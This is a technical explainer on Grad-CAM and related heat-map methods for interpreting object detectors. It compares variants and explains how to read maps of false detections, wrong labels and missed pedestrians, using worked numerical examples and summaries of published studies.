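Guided Grad-CAM, a second method from Selvaraju and colleagues, multiplies the enlarged heat map by a pixel-level gradient map to produce crisp outlines. They also report that such pixel-level maps look nearly identical for different classes, so the outlines of a coat show little about why the detector chose "person". *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, a 2025 review, describes LayerCAM as combining coarse maps from deep layers with finer ones from shallow layers, and reports that its maps still don't cover the whole target.

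### The main variants

Researchers have changed nearly every part of the Grad-CAM formula. The table below compares the resulting methods, where $g^k$ is channel $k$'s grid of gradients and $\circ$ is cell-by-cell multiplication. Except where noted, each method sums the contributions of all channels and keeps the positive part.

| Method | Contribution of channel $k$ | Work beyond the normal run | Poster in the four-cell example |
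|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | $\mathrm{mean}(g^k)\,A^k$ | Part of one backward pass | Three times as bright as the pedestrian |
| Grad-CAM++ | $\big[\sum_{ij} a^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})\big]A^k$ | The same, plus the coefficients $a$ | Lit |
| FullGrad-CAM | $g^k \circ A^k$ | Part of one backward pass | Dark |
| ODAM | $\mathrm{smooth}(g^k) \circ A^k$ | The same, plus smoothing | Dark before smoothing |
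| Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM++ weight times $A^k \circ \lvert g^k\rvert / \max\lvert g^k\rvert$ | As for Grad-CAM++ | Dark before smoothing |
| Eigen-CAM | $v_k A^k$, with $v$ the main pattern in the activations; no fixed sign | A matrix decomposition, no gradients | The only thing lit |
| Ablation-CAM | $\frac{y - y_{\text{without } k}}{y}\,A^k$ | One partial forward run per channel | Dark if the score responds linearly |

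Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole grid, so a feature that fills many cells gets a larger weight than an equally important one that fills few. As a result, the features of distant pedestrians get too little weight. Grad-CAM++ addresses this by replacing the plain average with coefficients calculated from second and third derivatives of the score. It still uses one weight per channel across the whole image, so the heat map can also highlight other objects that activate the same channels, such as a poster.

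FullGrad-CAM, from Liu and colleagues, skips the averaging and multiplies gradient by activation in each cell. HiResCAM computes the same product. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of detectors that look for animals in aerial images, chose HiResCAM and LayerCAM, which both skip the averaging, over Grad-CAM because its animals are often small, faint or partly hidden. Distant pedestrians are difficult in much the same way. But the study suggests taking the maps from the last block of Faster R-CNN's backbone, and in the common ResNet backbones that block has a stride of 32, so the 90-pixel pedestrian would still fit into one cell.

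ODAM smooths the gradients because those in single cells are noisy. Zhao and Chan blur each channel's gradient grid with a bell-shaped filter, whose width they adapt to the size of the detected object, and then multiply the result by the activations. The blur partly restores averaging. In the four-cell example, it would move some of the gradient at the top right onto the poster next to it, and the poster would start to reappear on the heat map. One ODAM map takes about 2 milliseconds. Zhao and Chan needed about three minutes per image for D-RISE, which hides random parts of the image thousands of times and records how the detection changes.

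Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM keeps Grad-CAM's channel weights but also multiplies each feature map by a space map. This grid holds the size of each gradient as a fraction of the largest in that channel. In the example, the method gives the pedestrian 0.4 and the poster 0. In *Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++*, Yamauchi found that the earlier method tended to mark only part of an object, such as the area near a teddy bear's nose, and attributed this to the plain averaging still used in the weights. He replaced them with Grad-CAM++ weights, calculated only over the region that belongs to the box.

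Eigen-CAM does not use the target score. It treats the layer's activations as a table with one row per cell and one column per channel, finds the single pattern across channels that accounts for the most activity, and shows how strongly each cell follows it. This requires no gradients and works on almost any network, which makes it convenient for YOLO models. But the map shows only what dominates the layer and is the same for every box and class in the frame, so it cannot explain a particular detection. In the four-cell example, the poster has the largest activation, so the map highlights only the poster, even when the engineer is asking about the pedestrian.

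Ablation-CAM does depend on the target. It sets one channel to zero, reruns the rest of the network and uses the relative fall in the score as that channel's weight. This helps when gradients are misleading, for instance when a score is already so high that small changes barely affect it. It needs one partial run per channel, or 512 runs for the larger branch of the detector in Kirchknopf's study. In a detector, the engineer has to read the same raw output each time, because the box may vanish from the final list. Like Grad-CAM, Ablation-CAM gives each channel only one weight, so if a channel responds to both the pedestrian and the poster, and the pedestrian's score depends on it, the heat map will highlight both.

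### What the published comparisons found

Both detector-specific papers report large gains over plain Grad-CAM on everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. Zhao and Chan tested FCOS on objects whose boxes fitted almost perfectly, with an IoU above 0.9. The brightest point lay inside the right box for 92 per cent of ODAM maps and 27 per cent of Grad-CAM maps. In CrowdHuman, a set of crowded scenes, it did so for 96 per cent of ODAM maps and 16 per cent of Grad-CAM maps. They also ran a deletion test, which removes the brightest regions first and records how fast the score falls. Lower results are better on this test, and ODAM's was 72.7 against 92.8 for Grad-CAM.

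ODAM maps still put heat on neighbouring people. In CrowdHuman, 57 per cent of the heat that fell on labelled objects lay inside other people's boxes, compared with 91 per cent for Grad-CAM. Part of that heat may well have been on the right person, because boxes in a crowd overlap. Zhao and Chan reduced ODAM's figure to 51 per cent by training the detector to produce separate maps for separate people. These maps looked better but did slightly worse in the deletion test, at 74.5. Zhao and Chan suggest that a map confined to one object leaves out context that the detector uses.

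The separated maps improved NMS. Two heavily overlapping boxes with dissimilar maps probably belong to two people, so the modified NMS keeps both. On CrowdHuman, this raised the share of people that FCOS found from 93.2 to 95.5 per cent, but increased the time per image from 0.11 to 0.18 seconds.

Yamauchi tested the heat map methods on Faster R-CNN's COCO detections with a class probability above 0.6. In the deletion test, where lower is better, Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++ scored 0.055, ODAM 0.113 and Grad-CAM 0.201. The brightest point fell inside the object's box in 98 per cent of Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++ maps, 92 per cent of ODAM maps and 39 per cent of Grad-CAM maps. ODAM had slightly more of its total heat within the object's exact outline than Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++, 55 per cent against 51.

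Each paper's method scores best in that paper's tests, but the ranking of the other methods varies between papers. In Zhao and Chan's deletion test, where lower is better, Grad-CAM++ scored 92.5, only slightly better than Grad-CAM's 92.8. In Yamauchi's deletion test, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.104, which was half of Grad-CAM's score and slightly better than ODAM's.

Liu and colleagues found that plain Grad-CAM outperformed FullGrad-CAM, whose formula is ODAM's without the smoothing. They picked one object at random from each of 5,000 COCO images and scored the maps so that higher is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.647 to FullGrad-CAM's 0.407 when they deleted the highlighted regions, and 0.129 to 0.005 when they inserted those regions into an empty image. The 0.005 means that FullGrad-CAM's highlighted regions almost never brought the detection back.

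The most likely explanation is the choice of layer. Liu and colleagues used layers very close to the outputs of YOLOv5s, where the gradient covers few cells, and they note its small active areas. Pasting a few tiny patches into a black image will not recreate a detection. Zhao and Chan used the pyramid layers of FCOS, which are several convolutions before its final scores, so the gradients there cover a wider area. Liu and colleagues' improved method, which learns how much to smooth from records of where people looked, raised the deletion score to 0.679. That fits the explanation, although the method also changes things other than the smoothing.

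These rankings may not hold for a different detector. They also come from confident or well-placed detections of everyday objects, whereas the pedestrians an engineer most wants to understand are small and score barely above the detection threshold. Before relying on a variant, the engineer should run a deletion test with the car's own detector, layer and footage.

### Methods from 2024 to 2026

Recent work has moved partly away from gradients. *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) computes heat maps for detection transformers, in which a fixed set of "object queries" each gather information from the image and turn it into at most one box. In every decoder layer, a query gives each image position a weight that determines how much information it takes from there. EIVE finds the query that produced the pedestrian's box and merges its weights from several layers into one map. It combines an arithmetic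 mean, which keeps regions that matter in only some layers, with a geometric mean, which favours regions that matter in all of them. The method needs only the detector's normal run, with no backward pass or masking. Xiang and colleagues report results equal to or better than existing methods on COCO, low-light photographs and the street scenes of Cityscapes.

Since EIVE has no target score, it cannot separate the evidence for "person" from the evidence for the box's left edge. Its weights are also never negative. A region that lowered the pedestrian's score can receive a high weight because a lot of information from it entered the query, and the map would show it as support. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research found raw attention weights unreliable for explaining a transformer's decisions. They respond that a query's weights belong to one particular box, but this only identifies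 which box the map describes, not how the information affected the score.

Other groups search for the important regions directly. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) divides the image into regions and looks for a small set that is enough to produce the detection. It applies this search to both the successes and failures of Grounding DINO and Florence-2, two large models that can find objects from a written description. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for search methods on the ground that gradient maps never measure how the output changes when part of the image is missing. Their experiments cover classifiers and models that answer questions about pictures, but not detectors. Search methods rank highest on the insertion and deletion tests in those experiments, but they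 also choose regions by nearly the same quantity that those tests score.

The simplest search adds one region at a time and tries every remaining region at each step. With 64 regions, the number Gu and colleagues use for classifiers, a complete ranking takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 runs of the model. At 10 milliseconds per run, this takes about 21 seconds, which is acceptable for a few important frames. But 64 regions covering a 1,920 by 1,080 camera frame would each be about 180 pixels across, twice the pedestrian's height of 90 pixels. Matching the 24-pixel cells of a stride-8 heat map would take 3,600 regions and about 6.5 million runs. Faster search strategies reduce the number of runs. Restricting the search to the area around the pedestrian also reduces it, but may leave out the part of the background that mattered.

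## Reading heat maps of false detections and wrong classes

When a detector puts a "person" box on a bollard or labels a pedestrian a cyclist, the accepted box has a score, so the engineer can compute a heat map for it just as for a correct detection. Interpreting the map is harder because the colours can make a weak response look strong, and a bright region does not show what the network mistook it for.

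### Colour scaling

Plotting software usually stretches each map to its own range before colouring it. Lucas, Lerma and colleagues (2022), in *RSI-Grad-CAM*, give the standard formula for the scaled value of each cell:

$$L'_{ij} = \frac{L_{ij} - \min L}{\max L - \min L}$$

The strongest cell always becomes 1 and appears red, however small its original value.

Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian and also puts a false "person" box on a wet bollard in the same frame. The pedestrian's map peaks at 0.9 and the bollard's at 0.05. Both maps have a minimum of zero, and the strongest map in the test set peaks at 1.8. The peaks after scaling are as follows.

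| Range used for scaling | Pedestrian's peak | Bollard's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Each detection's own map | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All maps in the image | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| All maps in the dataset | 0.50 | 0.03 |

The two maps look equally hot when scaled per detection, although one response is 18 times as strong as the other. Scaling per image reveals the difference only because the pedestrian is in the same frame. If the bollard were the only detection in the image, its map would set the range and peak at 1.00 again. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) found a similar effect in maps of where a network responds to a chosen concept. Scaling each image separately substantially raised the apparent response in images that did not contain the concept.

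Dataset scaling turns the bollard's map almost uniformly blue, so it no longer shows which part of the bollard raised the score. The engineer can plot the map both ways, or keep the per-detection colours and print the original peak value beside the map. A single extreme map can also compress the colour range of all the others. If one map in the set peaked at 18, the pedestrian's scaled peak would fall to 0.05. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) reduces this problem by scaling to the 99th percentile of the whole set instead of its maximum.

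A common scale makes maps comparable only if they come from the same layer and the same kind of score. A common scale also works badly for scores that have passed through a sigmoid or softmax, because gradients shrink as a probability approaches 1. Lucas and colleagues show a photograph of guitar picks that a classifier recognised with 100 per cent probability, but the photograph's Grad-CAM map was too faint to see. With a sigmoid, the gradient of a probability $p$ includes the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Other things being equal, the map for a detection at $p = 0.99$ would be about 25 times fainter than one at $p = 0.5$. Using the raw score, before the sigmoid or softmax, as the target avoids this fading.

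Even then, a brighter map may not mean higher confidence. Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps*, found that a "dog" map could be hotter for a picture of a cat than for a correctly classified dog. They put all the maps in a dataset on one scale, instead of scaling each map separately, and kept the negative values that Grad-CAM normally discards. The correlation between a map's total heat and the raw class score rose from 0.754 to 0.995 for cats and dogs, and from 0.892 to 0.999 for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

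Part of that agreement follows from how the maps are calculated, because some of their classifiers have the structure CAM was designed for, where the values in an unscaled map add up to almost exactly the class score. On handwritten digits, where they used a different kind of network, the correlation was negative with either scale, which they attribute to Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients. Detectors don't usually have CAM's structure either, so the score attached to the box is a better guide to the detector's confidence than the colour of the map.

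### A poster detected as a truck

Kirchknopf and colleagues proposed scaling at these three levels after seeing how much the choice of scaling affected the reading of a false detection. Their detector was a version of Tiny YOLOv3 adapted for reconfigurable chips. They trained it to find people, cycles, cars, trucks and trains, using public image datasets and private images from the company EYYES. They then ran it on 3,470 Cityscapes images from 21 cities, none of which they had used for training.

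In one street scene, the detector found a person correctly but also put a "truck" box on a red poster. With per-detection scaling, the truck's objectness and class maps were both strongly lit, as if the detector had high confidence in the box. Kirchknopf and colleagues suggest that the rectangular white lettering on the poster caused the error. Both maps faded sharply with dataset scaling, so the researchers concluded that the detector's confidence was actually low.

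That conclusion is reasonable for this network because its maps are in effect plots of the detector's raw scores, so a faint map indicates a comparatively low score. But the engineer could read the score directly from the detector's output.

The evidence that the lettering caused the error is weaker. A plot of truck scores shows that the detector responded to the poster as if it were a truck, but not which feature of the poster was responsible. The map may also be too coarse to separate the lettering from the red around it, since the finer of Tiny YOLOv3's two standard grids has 26 by 26 cells at this input size. Kirchknopf and colleagues don't report covering the lettering and running the detector again.

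They describe the dataset-scaled map of the truck but don't show it. They also present examples without error rates, so the study doesn't establish how often false detections have fainter maps than correct ones. They hope to use such maps to spot false detections while the detector is running, but faintness alone would probably also flag many real people, such as the low-scoring pedestrians in Florez-Zela's test.

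### Heat inside and outside a false box

If the map for the false "person" box is hottest on the bollard, the bollard's shape or colour may resemble a person's. If it is hottest on a zebra crossing beside the bollard, the surroundings may have contributed. The engineer needs maps of correct detections to decide between these readings. If crossings are just as hot in those maps, the crossing alone does not explain why this detection was wrong.

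*Det-LIME* (2026), a study of animal detectors, similarly cautions that heat on the background does not necessarily mean that the background alone produced a detection. Its method alters different combinations of image regions and measures how each change affects one detection. In one failure from the study, a Faster R-CNN detector mistook black ice for a seal.

Recent work on driving images adds little evidence on this point. Florez-Zela's 2026 audit explains only boxes that match a real pedestrian, so it contains no false detections. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) examines failures on thermal images generated to make a vehicle detector fail. It gives Grad-CAM overlays to GPT-4o, a language model that also interprets images, and asks what might have misled the detector. In one case, GPT-4o answered that the detector's attention was spread too widely over the road and landscape, which might have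 caused it to "misclassify or miss the object".

That answer could fit almost any error. The researchers withheld the detection results from GPT-4o to keep it from fitting its explanation to the outcome, so it had no information about which kind of error it was explaining. The question was also worded as if something had misled the detector. At best, the caption describes the heat map and suggests a cause to test.

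Engineers can sometimes reduce false detections without explaining each one. *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared training with 10 and 60 per cent background images, which contain no roadwork objects. The larger share cut false detections by more than 80 per cent. Individual classes in the final model still had up to 6 per cent false positives, which the paper describes as a problem because they could make a car brake inappropriately.

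### A pedestrian labelled a bicyclist

Borg, Jabangwe and colleagues (2021), in *Test Automation with Grad-CAM Heatmaps*, used Grad-CAM to investigate wrong labels for images from a camera fixed in a pedestrian underpass in Helsingborg, Sweden. Their network classified each whole image as pedestrian, dog walker, bicyclist or empty. They took its training images from 90 minutes of daytime video, and bicyclists appeared in only 253 of the 2,241 images they labelled. The network classified 80 per cent of the 110 daytime test images correctly.

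They also tried a few night-time images, which the classifier was not meant for. In one, a pedestrian stood at the far end of the underpass, and the classifier predicted "bicyclist" with 93.0 per cent confidence. The heat map was bright along the whole kerb.

The group therefore re-examined the training pictures of bicyclists. Several showed a dark puddle along the kerb, and many showed the rider at the far end of the tunnel. Borg and colleagues think the classifier had learned to associate the puddle with bicyclists and then mistook the sharp night-time shadows for water. They call this a clear example of biased training data.

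The puddle explanation fits the map, but they did not test it by removing the shadow or adding a puddle to a daytime picture. The pedestrian's position at the far end could also have made the label "bicyclist" more likely, and the lighting made the whole image unlike anything in the training set. A preference for common labels is unlikely to be the cause, because the training set had more than three times as many pedestrian images as bicyclist images.

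In a daytime image, the classifier labelled a dog walker a bicyclist with 99.6 per cent confidence, although the map was hottest around the dog. Borg and colleagues suggest that the person's position may have determined the label, since most dog walkers in the training images were on the pavement rather than in the bicycle lane. If so, the map highlighted the right part of the image but did not show that its position was the reason for the label.

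The group also averaged the maps over the whole test set. The average map showed strong heat on the left of the bicycle lane, which could be legitimate, but also in the top right corner and on the upper part of the left wall. They searched the training images and found nothing in those two places that should have affected the label. Maps of correctly classified images had already shown heat in the same corner and on the opposite wall, so an engineer who looked only at the errors might have wrongly concluded that this heat caused them.

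Averaging works well here because the camera is fixed, so each pixel shows the same piece of wall or floor in every picture. In a moving car, the same pixel may show a kerb in one frame and a bus in the next, so the average would mostly show where objects tend to appear. The engineer could instead crop each map around its bounding box and average the crops. If the software scales every map to the same range before averaging, a faint map counts as much as a strong one.

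Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was very small and that moving from a fixed underpass camera to one on a vehicle is a big step. Their heat maps helped them find suspicious training images, but the study does not show that the same approach works for a detector in a moving car.

### Comparing the maps for two labels

When the label is wrong, the engineer can compute one map for the label the detector gave and another for the correct label. Suppose the detector labels a woman wheeling a bicycle as a cyclist. The two maps should use the raw "cyclist" and "pedestrian" scores of the same candidate box, the same layer and the same colour scale. If the wheels are hot only in the "cyclist" map, the bicycle probably helped to produce the wrong label. Eigen-CAM is unsuitable for this comparison because it doesn't use the target score.

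The heat maps for "pedestrian" and "cyclist" often overlap almost completely. The two labels may share most of their evidence, since pedestrians and cyclists both have heads and torsos. The heat map's grid may also be too coarse to separate a person from a bicycle, or the method may respond too little to the choice of label. The overlap alone is not enough to determine the reason.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, measured how often this happens in image classifiers. For each network, they sampled 1,000 images, kept those it classified correctly, and compared the maps for its two highest-scoring labels. A method passed if the hottest 5 per cent of pixels in the two maps typically overlapped by less than half. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM passed for only one of four networks, DenseNet, and it failed for DenseNet too when they took the maps from a different late layer.

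Some overlap in that test is legitimate, because a network's top two classes may be closely related, such as two breeds of dog. However, Williamson and colleagues also report that most of the methods failed to separate clearly different classes. They did not test detectors or wrongly labelled images, but their results are a reason not to take similar maps as proof that the network used the same evidence for both labels.

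The deciding evidence can be almost invisible in both maps, as in this invented example. The numbers are the contributions of two regions to the woman's raw scores.

| Region | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Cyclist minus pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and torso | 5.0 | 5.2 | −0.2 |
| Wheels | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total | 6.0 | 5.4 | 0.6 |

The head and torso are hottest in both maps. After per-detection scaling, the wheels reach only 0.20 in the "cyclist" map and 0.04 in the "pedestrian" map. Yet the label depends on the wheels. Without them, "pedestrian" would score 5.2 and "cyclist" 5.0.

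The engineer can reveal this by using the "cyclist" score minus the "pedestrian" score as Grad-CAM's target. The map then highlights only the wheels, and reversing the subtraction highlights only the head and torso. Subtracting two finished maps is less reliable, because Grad-CAM has already removed their negative values and the plotting software may have rescaled them by different amounts. A map of the score difference is still an approximation, so a poor choice of layer can distort it too.

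Williamson and colleagues' own method, CASE, removes the part of the target label's gradient that points in the same direction as the average gradient of the three labels the network most often confuses with it. CASE passed the overlap test on all four ImageNet networks, although it has a built-in advantage on this test because it is designed to remove shared evidence. Its maps were not clearly more faithful than Grad-CAM's. Covering the hottest 5 per cent of pixels lowered a ResNet classifier's confidence by an average of 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, a difference that was not statistically significant.

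*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) proposes a more direct test for questions such as "Why sports car and not convertible?". The test alters the image and measures how well the highlighted regions distinguish the two labels. For the woman with the bicycle, the engineer could cover the wheels and check whether the "pedestrian" score overtakes the "cyclist" score.

Even a map that correctly highlights the wheels does not fully explain the error. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), a study of image classifiers, notes that heat maps show where a network made its decision but not which features it used. The detector may respond to any wheel near a person, or only to a body directly above one. The training labels could also be at fault. If annotators sometimes labelled people pushing bicycles as cyclists, the detector may have learned to do the same.

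## Explaining a pedestrian the detector missed

A missed pedestrian has no accepted box, so there is no obvious score for Grad-CAM to explain. The detector also computes scores for thousands of candidates that never become accepted boxes, and the gradient can start from any of these scores, but it is difficult to choose the right one. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) argue in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* that gradient methods cannot explain a missed object because the gradient has no starting point. That is true if the engineer has only the accepted boxes.

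A poor choice of target or layer can produce a convincing map that doesn't explain the miss. In a map computed for another pedestrian's box, the missed person will probably be dark whatever caused the miss. The same can happen in a map taken from just before a YOLO detector's outputs, because that map is in effect a plot of the detector's scores across the frame. *FireRescue* (2025), a study of drone images, reports that Grad-CAM maps "clearly reveal" why a YOLO detector missed several fire trucks, because the maps show almost no response where the trucks are. That weak response may only reflect the detector's low scores there, which would not explain why it missed the trucks.

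### Finding the score to explain

The engineer first saves every candidate box for the frame, with its scores and coordinates, before the confidence threshold and non-maximum suppression (NMS) remove any. A candidate matches the missed pedestrian if its IoU with his true box is at least 0.5 and it overlaps him more than it overlaps anyone else. The engineer then runs four checks to locate the failure.

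1. **Was there a matching candidate below the threshold?** If its "person" score was too low and no other class passed either, the target is that candidate's raw "person" score.
2. **Did NMS delete it?** If a matching "person" candidate passed the threshold and then disappeared, the fault lies in suppression. A map can only help confirm that the network found the pedestrian.
3. **Was it given another class?** If so, this is a wrong-class error, and the target is the wrong label's raw score minus the "person" score for the same candidate.
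4. **Was there no matching candidate at all?** The target is then the raw "person" score at the output that training would have assigned to the true box.

Several candidates may match the same person. Suppose one overlaps the true box with an IoU of 0.85 and scores 0.05, while another overlaps it with an IoU of 0.70 and scores 0.22. The engineer should normally explain the second, because it came closer to being accepted.

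*What's in the Black Box?* automates a similar sequence of checks. With a threshold of 0.3, the study used them to sort the objects that two detectors missed in COCO's everyday photographs.

| What went wrong | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate region covered the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| The detector moved a good region off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| No class passed the threshold | 58.2% | 77.9% |
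| Only a wrong class passed | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| A correct box passed but did not survive NMS | 7.1% | 6.6% |

The largest group combines very different failures, since candidates scoring 0.29 and 0.001 both count as background. The shares depend on the footage. In images from robots exploring underground, 83 to 95 per cent of misses fell into the background group. When a person rotated household objects in front of a robot, wrong classes were the main cause. An engineer would need to repeat the count on the car's own footage, because none of these datasets consists of street scenes from a vehicle.

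### A candidate just below the threshold

Suppose the detection threshold is 0.25, and the man who steps out between two parked vans at dusk has a well-placed candidate box with a score of 0.22. If the detector uses a sigmoid, the box's raw score is ln(0.22 / 0.78) = −1.27, and the threshold corresponds to a raw score of ln(0.25 / 0.75) = −1.10. A rise of 0.17 in the raw score would have been enough to detect him.

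The engineer computes a Grad-CAM map for the raw score, which highlights the pedestrian's head and shoulders. The map shows where the supporting evidence probably came from, but not why there was too little of it. Scaling the colours to this one map also hides how weak the response was.

Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so slightly that people could not see the change, but a classifier then gave a probability of more than 99.99 per cent that it showed an airliner. The probability of the dog's breed fell to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the Grad-CAM map for that breed still located the dog. They present this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust. For someone investigating a missed pedestrian, it also means that a map can look as good when the pedestrian score is near zero as when it is high.

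Comparing two maps is more informative than reading one. If the man scored 0.27 a few frames later, the engineer can map both frames using the same layer, raw score and colour scale. If his head is equally bright in both but his legs are bright only in the later frame, the legs may explain the difference in score.

Lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.20 would recover this man, but it would also admit every false box that scores between those values. The engineer has to count those boxes across many frames before changing the threshold, because a heat map of one pedestrian contains no information about them.

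### Two pedestrians and one surviving box

Now suppose a woman is walking slightly in front of a man. Their true boxes are the same size and overlap with an IoU of 0.6.

The detector finds both people and draws an accurate box around each, scoring the woman 0.91 and the man 0.78. Non-maximum suppression keeps the woman's box because it has the higher score, then deletes the man's because the overlap between the boxes is 0.6, above the limit of 0.5. The evaluator assigns the remaining box to the woman and records the man as missed.

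A map for the man's deleted candidate may look normal, with bright cells on the visible parts of him. It can't explain the miss, because NMS deleted his box after the network had finished. The engineer can confirm this by rerunning NMS on the saved candidates with an overlap limit of 0.65, which keeps both boxes. In other frames, the looser limit will also leave more duplicate boxes around single pedestrians.

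Poor calibration does not explain this miss, although *What's in the Black Box?* would attribute it to that, on the grounds that the best-placed box should have the highest score. Both boxes are well placed, and raising the man's score above 0.91 would only make NMS delete the woman's box instead. Changing how NMS compares boxes would be a better remedy. *A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives* (2025) describes a variant, Representative Region NMS, that uses the less-hidden parts of pedestrians, since the visible parts of two people usually overlap less than their full outlines.

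The checks can also go wrong in crowds. The woman's box has an IoU of 0.6 with the man's true box, so it would count as a match for him if the engineer used only the 0.5 rule. Suppose the network had never found the man but had produced several duplicate boxes for the woman. NMS would delete the duplicates, and the engineer could mistake one of them for the man's lost box. The engineer can avoid this mistake by requiring a candidate box to overlap the missed person's true box more than any other person's.

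### When no candidate matches

During training, every detector needs a rule for which of its outputs should respond to each true box. The original YOLO uses the grid cell that contains the object's centre. Many later detectors place boxes of preset sizes and shapes, called anchors, across the image and assign the true box to the anchors that overlap it most. The engineer can apply the same rule to the missed pedestrian. If the pedestrian's centre is 404 pixels across and 300 down in the network's input, and the relevant grid has a stride of 8 pixels, the pedestrian belongs to column 50 and row 37, counting from zero.

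During training, some newer detectors, including YOLOv8, choose which outputs should detect a pedestrian partly by how well the network's current predictions fit the true box, so an engineer cannot locate those outputs from geometry alone. The engineer can instead run this selection rule on the frame, supplying the pedestrian's true box by hand, and record which outputs it selects.

Two-stage detectors need a different approach. If the first stage of Faster R-CNN proposes no region around the man, the second stage never computes a "person" score for him. A missing score is less likely in a single-stage detector, which scores more candidate boxes. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, *What's in the Black Box?* gives 1,000 proposals for Faster R-CNN and 163,206 anchors for RetinaNet.

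The engineer can make a heat map for the first-stage objectness score of the anchor that fits the man best. The engineer can also pass his true box to the second stage as if the first had proposed it. If the second stage returns a "person" score of 0.8, it can recognise him and the failure lies in the proposals. If it returns 0.02, better proposals alone would not have been enough to detect him.

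The target should again be the raw score, because the sigmoid shrinks gradients near 0 as much as near 1. Even a map of the raw score is weak evidence here, because gradients measure the effect of small changes and it may take a large change for this detector to find the man.

### What an empty map can mean

Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that if their random-masking method, D-RISE, highlights nothing relevant in its map of a missed object, the detector may never have learned the necessary features. The same inference is not safe with Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero.

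One cell of the map might cover the man's head and the edge of a van. A channel that responds to heads contributes 0.5 to the cell, and a channel that responds to vans contributes −0.6. The total is −0.1, which the ReLU turns into 0. A cell in which the network responded to nothing would also be 0. A blank map could therefore mean that the network found no evidence for a pedestrian, or that other evidence outweighed what it found. It could also mean that the engineer chose the wrong output branch.

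An engineer can distinguish some of these possibilities by plotting the map without the ReLU, using different colours for positive and negative cells. But the cell above would still show only −0.1. To see that the network responded to the head, the engineer has to add up the positive and negative channel contributions separately.

*Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) describes a classifier that mistook a generated picture for human art. The heat map for "AI" was weak and lay near the lower edge of the picture, while the map for "human" was stronger and centred on a dog and its surroundings. A pedestrian detector may not have a second map to compare, because many detectors have no separate "background" score. The engineer then has to look for evidence against "person" within the "person" score itself.

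### Mapping the evidence against a pedestrian

Selvaraju and colleagues proposed a map for this purpose, which they call a counterfactual explanation. It reverses the sign of every gradient before averaging:

$$L^{-}_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(-\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The bright regions are those whose removal should raise the target score. The paper illustrates this with a photograph of a cat and a dog. The calculation needs no new pass through the network, because the result is the negative part of the sum, which the ordinary map discards.

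When a pedestrian is partly hidden, the negated map can help the engineer examine whatever is hiding the pedestrian. An occluder may lower the pedestrian's score because it contains features that count against "person", or simply because it hides parts of him that would have raised his score. The invented figures below show both possibilities for the man between the vans, whose candidate scored 0.22.

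| Contribution to the raw "person" score | Van counts against him | Van only hides him |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.27 | −2.27 |
| Head and torso | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| Front of the van | −0.80 | 0 |
| Total | −1.27 | −1.27 |

The ordinary map highlights only the head and torso in both cases, and the two maps look the same after scaling. The negated map highlights the van in the first case and is blank in the second. Cancelling the van's contribution in the first case would raise the raw score to −0.47 and the confidence to 0.38, above the threshold of 0.25. In the second case, the missing evidence would have come from the pedestrian's legs, which no heat map can highlight because they do not appear in the image.

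A blank negated map therefore does not rule out the van as a cause of the missed detection. A bright one only suggests a possible cause, because it relies on the same averaged gradients as the ordinary map. *Explainable Image Recognition via Enhanced Slot-attention Based Classifier* (2024) questions whether reversing the gradients reliably emphasises the regions behind a negative decision.

Researchers also disagree about what the bright regions mean. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) describes them as the regions the network would have used if the object behind its decision were absent. This agrees with the original interpretation for a photograph of a cat and a dog, because the dog lowers the "cat" score and would still be there without the cat. The original interpretation is safer for a detector with separate class scores, because a van can lower the "person" score without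 supporting any other label for that box.

Other methods assign positive and negative values by changing the image. *BSED* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2023) uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. It treats patches of the image as the players, covers many random combinations of them in black, and estimates how much each patch changes the detection score on average. The patches' exact Shapley values add up to the difference between the scores for the full image and a black one, so they give the size of a van's effect as well as its sign. But even this method cannot measure how the man's hidden legs would have affected the score, because covering the van with black does not reveal them.

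### Published analyses of missed objects

The closest published parallel to the man between the vans is a bus partly hidden by a car, in *Explain to Fix* (Gudovskiy, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2018). They used SSD, a single-stage detector, with a confidence threshold of 50 per cent, and it missed the bus, which scored 48 per cent. To find candidates that the threshold had discarded, they lowered it to 1 per cent and chose those with the greatest overlap and confidence.

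They explained that score with four methods, none of which was Grad-CAM. Their own method and LIME, which fits a simple model to altered copies of the image, both marked the car in front as evidence against the bus. A third method, which covers small patches of the image, found the important parts of the bus but did not mark the car. The fourth gave a map too noisy to interpret. An engineer using only one of the last two methods would not have suspected the car. The paper also reports that nearby objects of another class or unfamiliar background textures often cause misses, but gives no counts.

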